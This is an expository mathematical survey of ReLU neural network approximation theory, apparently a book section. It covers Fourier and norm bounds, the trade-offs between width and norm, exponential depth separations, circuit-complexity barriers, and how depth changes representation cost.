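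To bound the cost of a ReLU network, we have to weight each wave by the square of its frequency, because the slope of a wave changes at a rate of at most A|ξ|². Breiman used this quantity in 1993. *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* proves that, with a free linear term, the cost on a ball of radius r is at most

2r ∫ |ξ|² |f̂(ξ)| dξ.

For the bell-shaped function with 100 inputs, this gives a cost of at most 200 on the unit ball.

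The Fourier quantity is only an upper bound and can be far too high. A single ReLU has a norm of 1, but its Fourier quantity is infinite, as it is for every finite ReLU network that computes more than a linear function plus a constant. The paper also considers the difference between two waves of almost the same frequency. For cos(x) − cos(1.01x) between −1 and 1, the Fourier bound is about 4, while the total change in slope is about 0.03, because the two waves nearly cancel but the Fourier quantity adds their sizes. A large Fourier quantity is therefore no evidence that a function is hard to approximate, which is why Savarese and colleagues consider it unsuitable for proving depth separations.

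Another difficulty in applying the theorem is that Barron's quantity depends on f over the whole input space, although the guarantee covers only a ball. Changing f outside the ball can reduce the quantity, so Siegel and Xu define it as the smallest value over all extensions of f from the ball. Savarese and colleagues note that it is unclear what the best extension looks like.

### Three units with a cost of 4,000

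To see that few units do not imply a small norm, consider the tent

h(x) = (1/δ)[x + δ]+ − (2/δ)[x]+ + (1/δ)[x − δ]+.

The tent rises from 0 at −δ to 1 at the origin and falls back to 0 at δ. Three units are enough for any δ, but the norm, which is the total change in slope, is 4/δ, or 4,000 when δ = 0.001. The table compares the tent with x² between 0 and 1. The unit counts for x² come from joining points on the curve with straight lines.

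| | Tent with δ = 0.001 | x² |
|---|---|---|
| Units for a largest error of 0.01 | 3 | 5 |
| Units for a largest error of 0.0001 | 3 | 50 |
| Units for a largest error of 0.000001 | 3 | 500 |
| Units for an exact match | 3 | infinitely many |
| Cost | 4,000 | 2 |

The tent is the simpler function if we count units, and x² is the simpler one if we measure weights.

Allowing a small error everywhere hardly reduces the norm needed to approximate the tent. A function that stays within 0.01 of the tent must still climb by at least 0.98 over a distance of 0.001, and then fall by as much. It must also be nearly flat far from the tent, so its slope changes by at least 4 × 980 = 3,920 in total.

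A small average error is much easier to achieve than a small maximum error, because the tent is so narrow. Its root-mean-square value between −1 and 1 is about 0.018, so a network that outputs zero everywhere is within 0.02 of it by that measure.

A network with few units has a limited norm if its weights are also limited. If no weight exceeds T in absolute value, the input weights of a unit with d inputs have length at most T√d, so a network of k units has a norm of at most kT²√d. After the best rescaling, the largest weight in the tent with δ = 0.001 is about 45, so the bound is roughly 6,000.

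### Limiting width and norm together

If networks of bounded norm can approximate a function as closely as we like, also limiting the number of units loses very little accuracy. The sampled networks already satisfy both limits. Siegel proved that ReLU networks with n units, whose absolute output weights sum to at most R, reach the rate n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) even when the error is measured by its largest value. His proof refines methods from discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly one can divide a collection of objects. The same methods settle the older geometric question of how closely a sum of n line segments can approximate certain convex bodies. They also give networks that approximate the target's first derivatives, with a largest error of order n^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)).

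Larger output weights would hardly improve this. Siegel and Xu proved that the exponent stays the same if each output weight is limited separately instead of their sum. Siegel showed that even with no limit on the output weights, the error for the hardest function of norm 1 is at least of order (n log n)^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). So for a given number of units, removing the norm limit reduces the error by at most a logarithmic factor, and whether it does even that is an open problem.

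Functions with only a few derivatives are a different matter, because most of them have infinite cost when there are many inputs. Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks with applications to regression*, studied how well ReLU networks of any depth can approximate them under a norm limit K. Their norm is a product with one factor per layer, namely the largest sum of absolute incoming weights and bias for any unit in that layer. A hidden layer's factor counts as 1 if it is smaller. For targets with d inputs and derivatives up to order s bounded by 1, they proved that the largest error is at most of order

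K^(−s/(d + 1)),

as long as the network is wide and deep enough for the given K. If d is greater than 2s, the error for the hardest target is also at least of order

(K√L)^(−2s/(d − 2s)),

where L is the number of hidden layers. This lower bound holds at every width.

Jiao and colleagues derive it from these networks' limited ability to match random signs. A shortened version of the argument, ignoring constants, has four steps.

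1. Choose a grid of Nᵈ points and place a smooth bump on each. The limit on the derivatives allows a height of N^(−s). Give each bump a random sign, and let the target be their sum.

2. Suppose that a network stays within half a bump's height of the target. Multiply its output at each grid point by the sign of the bump there. The average of these products is at least N^(−s)/2.

3. A network with norm K cannot match most sign patterns that well. If we choose the best network for every pattern of signs on Nᵈ points, the average product is typically no more than K√L/√(Nᵈ), whatever the width.

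4. The two bounds conflict once N is larger than about (K√L)^(2/(d − 2s)). For some target, the error is then at least of order N^(−s), which is the stated bound.

The upper and lower bounds are far apart. With 10 inputs, one derivative, an error of 0.01, and the constants and L set to 1, a norm of 10²² is sufficient and a norm of 10⁸ is necessary. The upper bound is also not the best possible in simple cases. With one input and one derivative, it gives an error of order K^(−1/2), but joining n points on the graph with straight lines gives an error of order 1/n with a norm K of order n, so the error is of order K^(−1).

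The main disadvantage of limiting the norm is that extra width eventually stops reducing the error. A ReLU network with unrestricted weights can bring the error as close to zero as one likes by growing wider, but in the example with 10 inputs, a norm limit of 10,000 leaves an error of at least about 0.1 at any width. A tight limit can also exclude very simple functions. Jiao and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks under certain norm constraints cannot represent the absolute value of x.

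The smoothness needed to remove this loss is known fairly precisely. For functions of d inputs with fewer than d/2 derivatives, the lower bound implies that the norm must grow as the error shrinks. With (d + 3)/2 or more derivatives, one hidden layer can reach any accuracy with a fixed norm. For 10 inputs, these thresholds are 5 and 6.5 derivatives.

Maiale and colleagues extended the work of Jiao and colleagues to other activations in December 2025. Their lower bound has the same form. Their upper bound for a network of width W is of order

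W^(−s/d) + K^(−1),

provided that K is at least a constant times W. Read on its own, this suggests that the norm need only be as large as the width or 1/ε, whichever is greater. However, the construction in their proof uses a much larger norm, of order ε^(−(d/s + m)), where m is log₂d rounded up. With 10 inputs, one derivative and an error of 0.01, that is 10²⁸, more than the 10²² that Jiao and colleagues need for ReLUs. The proof therefore supports a weaker rate than the theorem states.

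## How many units does extra depth save?

For some functions, adding layers reduces the number of units exponentially. The best-known example is a sawtooth with one input, where the reduction builds up over many layers. With many inputs, a single extra layer can give an exponential reduction. However, some of the theorems that prove these reductions apply only when another quantity is exponentially large, such as the slope of the target function or the distance of the inputs from the origin.

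### Folding an interval

On the interval from 0 to 1, the tent map

g(x) = 2[x]+ − 4[x − 1/2]+

rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, composed this map with itself. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, g(x) runs through the whole interval from 0 to 1, so g(g(x)) completes a full tent. As x goes on from 1/2 to 1, g(x) runs back from 1 to 0, and g(g(x)) completes a second tent. Each further composition doubles the number of teeth. After k compositions, the sawtooth has 2^(k−1) teeth and 2^k straight pieces, each with a slope of 2^k or −2^k.

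Each composition adds one hidden layer of two units, because the next layer can take the weighted sum 2[x]+ − 4[x − 1/2]+ directly as its input. The k-fold sawtooth therefore needs only 2k units at depth k + 1. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a third unit in each layer, which keeps the tent at zero to the right of 1.

With one hidden layer, a network needs at least 1,023 units to produce the 1,024 pieces at k = 10, one for each kink. Intermediate depths also work, since composing the 5-fold sawtooth with itself gives the 10-fold one. The table lists networks that compute the 10-fold sawtooth exactly.

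| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |

As the third section showed, L hidden layers of N units give at most (N + 1)^L pieces. Two hidden layers therefore need at least 31 units each, so the 32 in the table are close to the minimum. In general, L hidden layers need about 2^(k/L) units each. One more layer lowers this to about 2^(k/(L + 1)), which is the old width raised to the power L/(L + 1). The saving is exponential only if the depth grows with k.

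Telgarsky's lower bound also covers rough approximations. He labelled the 2^k points 0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k, … alternately 0 and 1, and counted a network's output as 1 if it was at least 1/2 and as 0 otherwise. The sawtooth gets every label right. For a broken line with p pieces, the resulting label changes so seldom that it is constant on each of at most 2p intervals. Wherever such an interval contains three or more of the points, at least a third of them have the wrong label. The broken line therefore mislabels at least a fraction

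(2^k − 4p)/(3·2^k)

of all the points. For k = 10 and one hidden layer of 100 units, p is at most 101, so at least 20% of the labels are wrong.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the argument to the average error over a cube of any dimension, using a target that depends on only one input. For every whole number m, he constructs a target that a ReLU network with 2m³ + 8 layers and 3m³ + 12 units can compute. Every network with at most m layers and 2^m units has an average error of at least 1/64 on that target. For m = 20, a network of 24,012 units computes a function that no 20-layer network of a million units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. The theorem also covers units that take a maximum, and a version of it covers weighted sums of decision trees.

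The slope of the sawtooth doubles with every layer, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 2^k. Telgarsky remarked in 2015 that a statistical analysis based on this constant can erase the benefit of depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the norm needed to represent the sawtooth grows exponentially at every depth.

### Squaring a number with 17 units

Sawtooths also help to approximate functions that are not steep at all. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, used them for x² on the interval from 0 to 1. Let f_m be the broken line that joins points on the curve at the ends of 2^m equal pieces. Going from f_(m−1) to f_m adds the midpoint of every old piece. The old line lies above the curve there by a quarter of the squared length of the piece, which is 4^(−m). The new line is lower by exactly this amount at the midpoints and by nothing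 at the old points, so the difference between the two lines is a row of 2^(m−1) tents of height 4^(−m). This is the m-fold sawtooth g_m divided by 4^m. Starting from f₀(x) = x, we get

f_m(x) = x − Σ g_s(x)/4^s,  where s runs from 1 to m.

With m hidden layers, the largest error is 4^(−(m + 1)), so each extra layer divides it by four. Two units per layer produce the next sawtooth, and from the second layer on, a third unit carries the running total. The total is never negative, so a ReLU passes it on unchanged. The network has 3m − 1 units. An error of 0.0001 takes 6 hidden layers and 17 units, compared with at least 35 units in one hidden layer. An error of one billionth takes 14 hidden layers and 41 units, compared with more than 11,000 units in one hidden layer.

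A network of fixed depth cannot achieve this. The number of pieces must grow as 1/√ε, so a network with L hidden layers needs a width of order ε^(−1/(2L)). Yarotsky proved a bound of this order for every nonlinear function with two continuous derivatives. To approximate x² with an error of one billionth, a network with two hidden layers needs at least 105 units in each.

Since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), deep networks can also multiply, and hence compute polynomials, with a similar number of units. Yarotsky combined polynomials on small cubes to approximate every function of d inputs with s bounded derivatives, using at most about ε^(−d/s)·log(1/ε) units and a depth of order log(1/ε). This unit count matches the classical rate apart from the logarithm. Most smooth functions need more units than x², however. Yarotsky showed that for every d and s, some function with s derivatives requires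 a size of order at least ε^(−d/(9s)) for arbitrarily small errors, at any depth. The logarithmic unit count for x² comes from its self-similar structure, which a general smooth function lacks.

### One extra layer with many inputs

A sawtooth in one variable cannot show an exponential gap between two neighbouring depths. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found such a gap between depths 2 and 3 by using many inputs. Their target is nearly radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the distance |x| from the origin. With d inputs, it switches sign between about d² thin spherical shells, and its slopes are at most polynomial in d.

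A depth-3 network can approximate such a function with a width of order d^(19/4). The first hidden layer approximates each xᵢ², the sum of these squares is |x|², and the second hidden layer applies a function of one variable to that sum. At depth 2, however, every network of width up to ce^(cd) has an expected squared error of at least c, where c is a fixed positive number. This bound holds for weights of any size, even if each unit has its own activation.

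The proof compares the waves that make up the network with those that make up the target. A single unit changes in only one direction, so all its waves point along one line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir chose the distribution of the inputs so that weighting the error by it blurs this line into a tube of fixed radius. After this weighting, the waves of a network with N units all lie in N tubes. At high frequencies, these tubes cover at most about a fraction Ne^(−d) of all directions. The target has plenty of high-frequency waves, spread evenly over all directions, so the tubes miss most of them unless N is exponentially large.

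The argument doesn't use the size of the weights, but it depends on a heavy-tailed input distribution. Inputs occur at every distance from the origin, and the probability that an input lies farther than r from the origin falls only as a power of r.

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, used bounded inputs instead. Each input is a pair of points x and x′, drawn uniformly and independently from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is

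sin(πd³ x·x′).

For d = 10, the sine completes 1,000 oscillations as x·x′ goes from −1 to 1, and in general its slopes are of order d³. Since x and x′ have length 1, x·x′ = |x + x′|²/2 − 1, so a depth-3 network can again add up squares and then apply a function of one variable. It can achieve an error of at most ε everywhere with width 16πd⁵/ε and weights of at most 2πd³. A depth-2 network with weights of at most 2^d needs a width of 2 to a power of order d·log d even to get below a fixed error.

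Daniely's proof splits the target into polynomials of x·x′ of different degrees. A unit depends on x and x′ only through one direction in each sphere, so it can match very little of any high-degree part. How much it matches also depends on the size of its output, so the proof has to limit the weights. The bound is useful only when d is fairly large. His formula gives no useful lower bound for d = 10, but for d = 50 it gives more than 10¹⁷ units.

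### Is the number of inputs really to blame?

In both theorems the slope of the target grows with d. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, pointed out that this makes the cause of the difficulty unclear. Dividing a target by its steepest slope L reduces the slope to 1, but the error that the theorem rules out shrinks by the same factor. Stretching the input region by a factor of L also reduces the slope to 1 and leaves the error unchanged, but it makes the region larger. In Daniely's case, a target of slope 1 on a bounded region is hard to approximate only to errors below a constant times d^(−3). The large width could therefore be due to the high accuracy required and not to the number of inputs.

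They then asked whether depth 3 still has an exponential advantage if slope, accuracy and region all stay fixed while d grows. For radial targets it does not. A depth-2 network of width at most

(d/ε)^(C/ε⁹)

approximates any radial function with slopes of at most 1 on the unit ball, where C is a constant. This is a polynomial in d for every fixed ε, although for ε = 0.1 the exponent is a billion times C. The theorem rules out exponential growth in d, but it doesn't show that depth-2 networks of a realistic size can do the job.

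*Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) answered the question for non-radial targets. Its target has a bounded slope, and all inputs lie in the unit ball. Depth-3 networks of polynomial size with polynomial weights can approximate the target to any accuracy, but a depth-2 network needs exponential width or exponential weights to get its error below a fixed threshold of 0.05.

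The target is a continuous version of a function from computer science that takes two strings of zeros and ones, counts the places where both have a one, and returns whether the count is odd. Earlier work had shown that no small depth-2 circuit computes this function correctly on all strings. The new proof also rules out small depth-2 networks that are right only most of the time. Given such a network, one can scramble a pair of strings at random without changing the answer, run the network on many scrambled versions, and average the outputs. The average is still a depth-2 network, and it would be right on every pair, which contradicts the earlier result.

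The input distribution matters here. Most of its probability lies close to a discrete set of exponentially many points. For inputs distributed uniformly over the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ instead, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues had proved in 2021 that a depth-2 network of width polynomial in d can approximate every target with a bounded slope to any fixed mean-square accuracy.

A short calculation shows why this is plausible. We can write the target as a sum of products of cosines, one factor per coordinate, with whole-number frequencies k₁, …, k_d. The mean square of the slope is then the sum of the squared amplitudes, each multiplied by π²/4 times the sum of that term's squared frequencies. If the slope is at most 1, dropping the terms whose squared frequencies sum to more than 40 adds at most 0.1 to the root-mean-square error. Each remaining term involves at most 40 coordinates, and the number of these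 terms grows as d⁴⁰. Each is a sum of waves in single directions, which one hidden layer can approximate, so the width is polynomial in d, though again with a large exponent.

### An exponential saving at every depth

For ten years, researchers knew of no exponential separation between two fixed depths when the smaller was 3 or more. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, August 2026) proved one for every pair of neighbouring depths.

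For every depth k ≥ 2 and every number of inputs d ≥ 2, he constructs a target with values between 0 and 1 and slopes of at most 1. A ReLU network of depth k + 1 and width at most Cd⁴ computes it exactly, where C is a constant. Every network of depth k and width at most

2^d / (2d(k − 1))

has an expected squared error of at least 1/24, whatever the size of its weights. A network that outputs 1/2 for every input has an error of 1/12, so networks below this width can at best halve the error of a constant. For 50 inputs, the theorem rules out depth-3 networks with up to 5.6 trillion units per layer.

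The proof builds a hard target for each depth out of many small copies of the previous one.

1. Start with the tent 1 − |x₁| on the cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, with uniformly distributed inputs. A network of depth 1 has no hidden layer and computes a linear function plus a constant. The best choice is the constant 1/2, with an error of 1/12.

2. Place a tiny cube near each of the 2^d points whose coordinates are all 1/2 or −1/2. Define a map S that enlarges every tiny cube to the full cube, and apply the old target after S. The new target contains an exact copy of the old one in each tiny cube. Computing S takes one extra hidden layer with a width of order d⁴.

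3. Shift the tiny cubes slightly so that no hyperplane meets more than d of them. Without the shift, the hyperplane x₁ = 1/2 would pass through half of all the cubes.

4. Consider a network of width w that tries to match the new target. Each unit in its first hidden layer has its crease along one hyperplane, so these creases meet at most wd of the 2^d tiny cubes.

5. In every other tiny cube, each first-layer unit is either off throughout or on throughout. The whole first layer is then linear there and merges with the next one, so the network behaves like one that is a layer shallower. It therefore does badly on that copy of the old target.

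Going through steps 2 to 5 a total of k − 1 times shows that the error is at least

(1/12)(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1),

which is at least 1/24 for the widths in the theorem. The argument needs only the positions of the creases, so the size of the weights never matters.

The width is of order d⁴ because the network has to identify which corner an input is near to undo the shift for that corner. It does this with about d³ features, each of which uses 2d units to compute whether some subset of the coordinates contains an odd or even number of negative values.

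### Where the exponential quantity sits

Safran has to shrink the tiny cubes by a factor of 2 to a power of order d³ so that no hyperplane meets more than d of them. Enlarging them again makes the target extremely steep. Finally, stretching the input space reduces the slope to 1 and moves all the inputs to a distance of 2 to a power of order (k − 1)d³ from the origin.

Rescaling the inputs cannot avoid this. Safran considers the radius of the input region times the target's steepest slope, divided by the range of the target's values. This ratio stays the same when the inputs or outputs are multiplied by a constant. It is 2 to a power of order d³ for his hierarchy at k = 3, and of order 2^k for the k-fold sawtooth. The table compares the theorems for targets whose values have a range of order 1.

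| Theorem | Depths | Weights of the shallower network | Inputs | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky | m and about 2m³ | any size | uniform on a cube | exponential in m³ |
| Eldan and Shamir | 2 and 3 | any size | heavy-tailed | polynomial in d |
| Daniely | 2 and 3 | at most 2^d | uniform on two unit spheres | of order d³ |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant | 2 and 3 | at most exponential in d | clustered in the unit ball | constant |
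| Safran | k and k + 1 | any size | at exponential distance | 1 |

With one input, depth can save exponentially many units only if the target is very steep or the allowed error is very small. A broken line with 50 pieces comes within 0.01 of any function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slopes are at most 1, so 50 units in one hidden layer are enough. The 10-fold sawtooth, scaled down to a slope of 1, is less than 0.001 high, so a constant approximates it to within 0.0005. In the sawtooth theorem, the number of units grows in proportion to the slope with one hidden layer, and in proportion to the logarithm of the slope when the depth is unrestricted. For x², whose slope is at most 2, the saving grows with the accuracy 1/ε instead.

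Safran, Reichman and Valiant show that growth in the number of inputs alone can require exponentially many units in a depth-2 network. They assume a limit on the weights of only the depth-2 network, and that limit is loose. Nobody has yet removed it while keeping both the slope and the input region bounded. Safran's theorem for k = 2 removes it for bounded input regions, but the radius of those regions grows exponentially with d.

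Cutting off the tails of Eldan and Shamir's distribution would not have been enough. With unrestricted weights, a network's output can grow so steeply that all of its error comes from rare, distant inputs, which the cut removes.

Saving units is also of limited use if training cannot find the deeper network. Safran, Eldan and Shamir cite evidence that rapidly oscillating functions are hard to learn with gradient-based methods, and the same oscillations make many of these targets hard for shallow networks to approximate.

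### The circuit barrier

Vardi and Shamir (2020) showed in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* that a version of the hierarchy with moderate slopes and distances would settle long-standing problems in computer science. These problems concern threshold circuits, which are networks whose inputs, units and outputs are all 0 or 1. Complexity theorists have looked for functions that small threshold circuits of one fixed depth can compute but small shallower ones cannot. They have found such functions only for depth 3 against depth 2, and only if the weights at depth 2 are at most polynomial in the number of inputs.

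Suppose that, for some k ≥ 4, a function has a polynomial-size ReLU network of some constant depth greater than k but none of depth k. Vardi and Shamir show that, under mild conditions on the function and the inputs, threshold circuits of depth k − 2 are then weaker than those of some larger constant depth. Such a function would settle the case of depth-2 circuits with unrestricted weights if k = 4, and the open problem for depth 3 if k = 5. Proving that one exists for k ≥ 6 would establish limits on circuits of depth 4 or more. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that a broad class of proofs, including most known techniques, cannot establish such limits if certain pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe.

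The link comes from a theorem about weights. If a ReLU network of depth k and polynomial size approximates a function with moderate values, then a network of depth 3k + 3 and polynomial size also approximates it, with weights bounded by a polynomial in d, however large the original weights were. Extra layers can therefore replace exponentially large weights in ReLU networks of constant depth. Most layers of the deeper network act as a threshold circuit. If a shallower circuit could always replace that part, the whole network would shrink to depth k, which contradicts the assumption that depth k is too small.

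One of Vardi and Shamir's conditions is that nearly all the inputs lie in a box whose side length is polynomial in d. Safran's inputs all lie exponentially far outside any such box, so his theorem has no known consequences for circuits. He suggests separating depth 4 from depth 3 under these conditions as the next step, because the barrier applies only when the shallower network has depth 4 or more. This will require a new kind of target function, because Vardi and Shamir proved that constant depths above 3 have no advantage over depth 3 under their conditions for radial functions or functions of a single coordinate.

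### Exact computation

Theorems about exact computation can avoid the exponential scale, because they rule out only networks that match the target at every point. Safran also gives a target on the cube from −1 to 1, with slopes of at most 2√d, that a depth-4 network of polynomial width computes exactly. A depth-3 network needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first hidden layer to compute it exactly. The target has 2^(d−1) points around which no depth-2 network can match it, however small the neighbourhood. A crease from the first layer must pass through each of these points, since otherwise that layer would be linear nearby and could be merged with the next, leaving a depth-2 network. No crease can pass through more than d of the points, which gives the bound.

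Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, study a function of n inputs that are each 0 or 1. The function pairs the i-th input with the square root of the i-th prime and multiplies together the square roots whose inputs are 1. A network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes this function, and any network of depth D and width w that computes it must satisfy w^D ≥ c·2^n for some constant c.

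Their proof counts the routes through the network. For inputs of 0 and 1, every output is the sum of the weight products along some of the routes, and there are only about w^D routes. The 2^n values of the target are linearly independent over the rationals, so the network needs at least 2^n routes. Rounding destroys this independence, and Krishnan and Mossel note that a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the first n binary digits of the same target.

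## Does extra depth reduce the norm?

With several inputs, extra depth can greatly reduce the norm. Some functions have an infinite representation cost at depth 2 and a small one at depth 3. Others need an exponentially large norm at depth 2 but only a polynomial one at depth 3. With a single input, the reduction depends on how one measures the weights. Depth can reduce the sum of squares from millions to hundreds, but it never reduces the path norm by more than a factor of two.

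The width separations of the previous section show that a shallow network needs exponentially many units to approximate some targets. This is no obstacle if the number of units is unlimited, because the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a depth-2 network can approximate any continuous target. Ongie and colleagues therefore proposed in 2019 to ask how much depth reduces the norm.

The representation cost R_L(f) is the smallest sum of squared weights that lets depth-L networks approximate f arbitrarily well, divided by L. At depth 2, this is the half-sum of squares from the earlier sections. Below, the sum excludes biases unless stated otherwise.

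### The pyramid at depth 3

The pyramid [1 − |x₁| − |x₂|]+ has infinite norm at depth 2, but five units compute it exactly at depth 3. The first hidden layer computes [x₁]+, [−x₁]+, [x₂]+ and [−x₂]+, which add up to |x₁| + |x₂|. The single unit in the second hidden layer subtracts this sum from 1 and replaces negative values with 0. All nine weights are 1 or −1, so the sum of squares is 9. Rescaling the layers without changing the function lowers it to about 7.56, which makes R₃ at most 2.52. With d inputs, the same construction shows that R₃ is at most (2d)^(2/3), or about 34 for 100 inputs.

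Many other functions, like the pyramid, have a finite norm at depth 3 but not at depth 2. Ongie and Parhi cite a recent result that, for up to 11 inputs, depth-3 networks can compute every continuous piecewise-linear function with finitely many pieces. All these functions therefore have a finite norm at depth 3. By McCarty's theorem, only those that a finite depth-2 network computes exactly have a finite norm at depth 2.

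The norm is infinite because the definition requires arbitrarily good approximation on the whole plane. For a fixed error on a bounded region, some depth-2 network with a finite norm is enough, but the pyramid example doesn't show how large that norm must be. Ongie and colleagues left this question open.

### An exponential gap between depths 2 and 3

Parkinson and colleagues answered this question for a different target, a rapidly oscillating function of x·x′, where x and x′ lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Daniely had used this function to separate depth 2 from depth 3 by width. At depth 3, a weight norm polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough to approximate the target to within ε everywhere. At depth 2, even a fixed root-mean-square error requires a weight norm of 2 to a power of order d log d. The norm includes the biases.

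The proof turns a network with a low norm into one with few units.

1. Suppose that a depth-2 network of any width has cost R and a root-mean-square error below 0.00005.

2. Draw units from it at random, as in Maurey's sampling argument. About 3R²/0.00005² units, or 1.2 billion times R², give a new network that differs from the first by at most 0.00005. Its squared weights sum to at most 4R, so no weight exceeds 2√R.

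3. The new network has an error below 0.0001. By Daniely's theorem, a depth-2 network this accurate needs a width of 2 to a power of order d log d, unless some of its weights exceed 2^d.

4. If no weight exceeds 2^d, then R² must be about as large as this width. If some weight does, then 2√R is greater than 2^d, and R is greater than 4^(d−1). The cost is exponential in both cases.

The second case gives a slightly weaker bound than the one Parkinson and colleagues state. The full bound follows from Daniely's proof, which shows that the width times a power of the largest weight must be at least 2 to a power of order d log d. Larger weights can therefore replace only a limited number of units, and R limits both the width and the largest weight.

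The depth-3 half is easier. Daniely's depth-3 network has polynomially many units and polynomial weights, so its sum of squares is polynomial too.

Parkinson and colleagues also prove more explicit bounds for a modified target, which applies a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1 to √d·(x·x′). Depth-3 networks can approximate this function to any accuracy with a cost of order d^(5/2), which does not grow as the error shrinks. At depth 2, there is a constant C such that, for large enough d, every network with a cost below 2^(Cd) has a mean-square error of at least 0.00027.

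The slopes of this target grow as d^(3/2), and Parkinson and colleagues describe finding a separation with bounded slopes as an unsolved challenge. The target of Safran, Reichman and Valiant from the previous section appears to give such a separation. Its depth-3 networks have polynomial size and weights, so their norm is polynomial. At depth 2 the norm must be exponential, because by the sampling argument a low norm would give a narrow network with small weights, which the theorem rules out.

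Adding a layer never makes a cheap function expensive. To add one, replace the output t by the two units [t]+ and [−t]+ and subtract the second from the first. For a single output, Ongie and Parhi use this to show that

R₃(f) ≤ (4R₂(f) + 2)/3,

with a similar bound at every depth. Any large gap between depths 2 and 3 is therefore in favour of depth 3.

Still, Parkinson and colleagues warn against comparing the values of R₂ and R₃ directly. Doubling a function doubles R₂ but multiplies R₃ by only 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. An exponential gap between the two remains when the function is rescaled, but a smaller gap may disappear.

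### What depth does to a linear map

The change of scale is easiest to see in a deep linear network, which has no activation function and multiplies its input by one matrix after another. Extra layers change the weight norm needed to compute each function without enlarging the set of functions the network can compute.

Suppose first that each layer has a single weight and that the product of the L weights must be σ. By the AM-GM inequality, the average of their squares is at least σ^(2/L), with equality when all the weights have the same size.

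A matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions by factors σ₁, σ₂, …, its singular values. We can give each of these directions its own chain of weights. A known result on matrix factorisation, which Ongie and Parhi take as their starting point, shows that no other arrangement is cheaper, so

R_L = Σ σᵢ^(2/L).

The table applies this to two matrices.

| Depth | Cost with singular values 9 and 0 | Cost with singular values 4 and 4 |
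|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 5.04 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 2.64 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 |

At depth 2, the matrix that stretches both directions moderately has the smaller norm, but from depth 3 on, the matrix that stretches a single direction a lot does. As depth goes to infinity, the norm approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of the matrix.

### ReLU networks above depth 2

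Ongie and Parhi proved that the cost of ReLU networks scales in the same way. For every depth L,

R_L(f + g) ≤ R_L(f) + R_L(g)  and  R_L(cf) = |c|^(2/L) R_L(f).

The first property follows as at depth 2, by placing two networks side by side. The second follows by multiplying the weights of every layer by |c|^(1/L), adjusting the biases to match, and changing the sign of the last layer if c is negative.

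Raising the cost to the power L/2 gives a quantity that doubles when the function doubles. Write ‖f‖ for R_L(f)^(L/2). At depth 2 it satisfies the usual triangle inequality. At greater depths, the two properties above imply only

‖f + g‖ ≤ 2^(L/2 − 1) (‖f‖ + ‖g‖).

Mathematicians call such a quantity a quasi-norm. (This one is zero for constants, so strictly speaking it is a quasi-seminorm.)

The weaker inequality does not rule out that ‖f‖ is a true norm. Ongie and Parhi ruled this out for L > 2 when the network has at least two inputs and two outputs and the input region contains a ball. They showed that the set of functions with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 is not convex, so the average of two functions in the set can lie outside it.

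An example on the whole plane shows how this happens. The functions ([x₁]+, 0) and (0, [x₂]+) each have R_L at most 1, because a chain of L weights equal to 1 computes each one. Their average is (½[x₁]+, ½[x₂]+). Where both inputs are positive, the average halves each of them, so its derivative has two singular values of 1/2. Ongie and Parhi prove that the product of the two largest singular values of a function's derivative is at most (R_L/2)^L at almost every point. Here the product is 1/4, so the average has R_L at least 2^(1 − 2/L), which is 1.26 at depth 3 and 1.41 at depth 4.

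As a result, fitting data is no longer the convex problem in the space of functions that it was at depth 2. But for N data points, Ongie and Parhi prove that at least one best function is a finite network with at most N² units in each hidden layer, whatever the depth. At depth 2, N units were enough.

The non-convexity theorem does not cover single-output networks, which most of the theory above is about. Ongie and Parhi also leave open whether some true norm agrees with the quasi-norm up to constant factors.

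### Infinite depth and the bottleneck rank

For a linear map, the cost tends to the rank as depth grows. In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022), Jacot proved that for ReLU networks, the limiting cost of a piecewise-linear function on a bounded region lies between two generalisations of rank.

- The Jacobian rank is the largest rank that the function's derivative has at any point where it exists.
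- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which one can reduce the inputs to k numbers and then compute the outputs from those numbers alone. Both steps must be continuous and piecewise linear.

A simple construction gives the upper bound. The first few layers compute the k numbers, shifted so that they are never negative, and the last few compute the outputs. Each layer in between passes the k numbers on unchanged, using k weights equal to 1. The sum of squares is at most Lk plus a constant, so dividing by L gives a bound that tends to k as L grows.

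The lower bound follows from an extension of the singular-value inequality above. If the derivative has rank r at some point and the product of its nonzero singular values there is P, then R_L is at least r·P^(2/(rL)), which tends to r as L grows.

Jacot conjectured that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. The two bounds prove this whenever the Jacobian rank equals the bottleneck rank, for example when the function is a linear map with an invertible piecewise-linear map applied before and after it. The two ranks differ for a function built from three separate pyramids in the plane, where the height of each pyramid moves a two-dimensional output away from zero in its own direction. Near any point the output moves along at most one line, so the Jacobian rank is 1.

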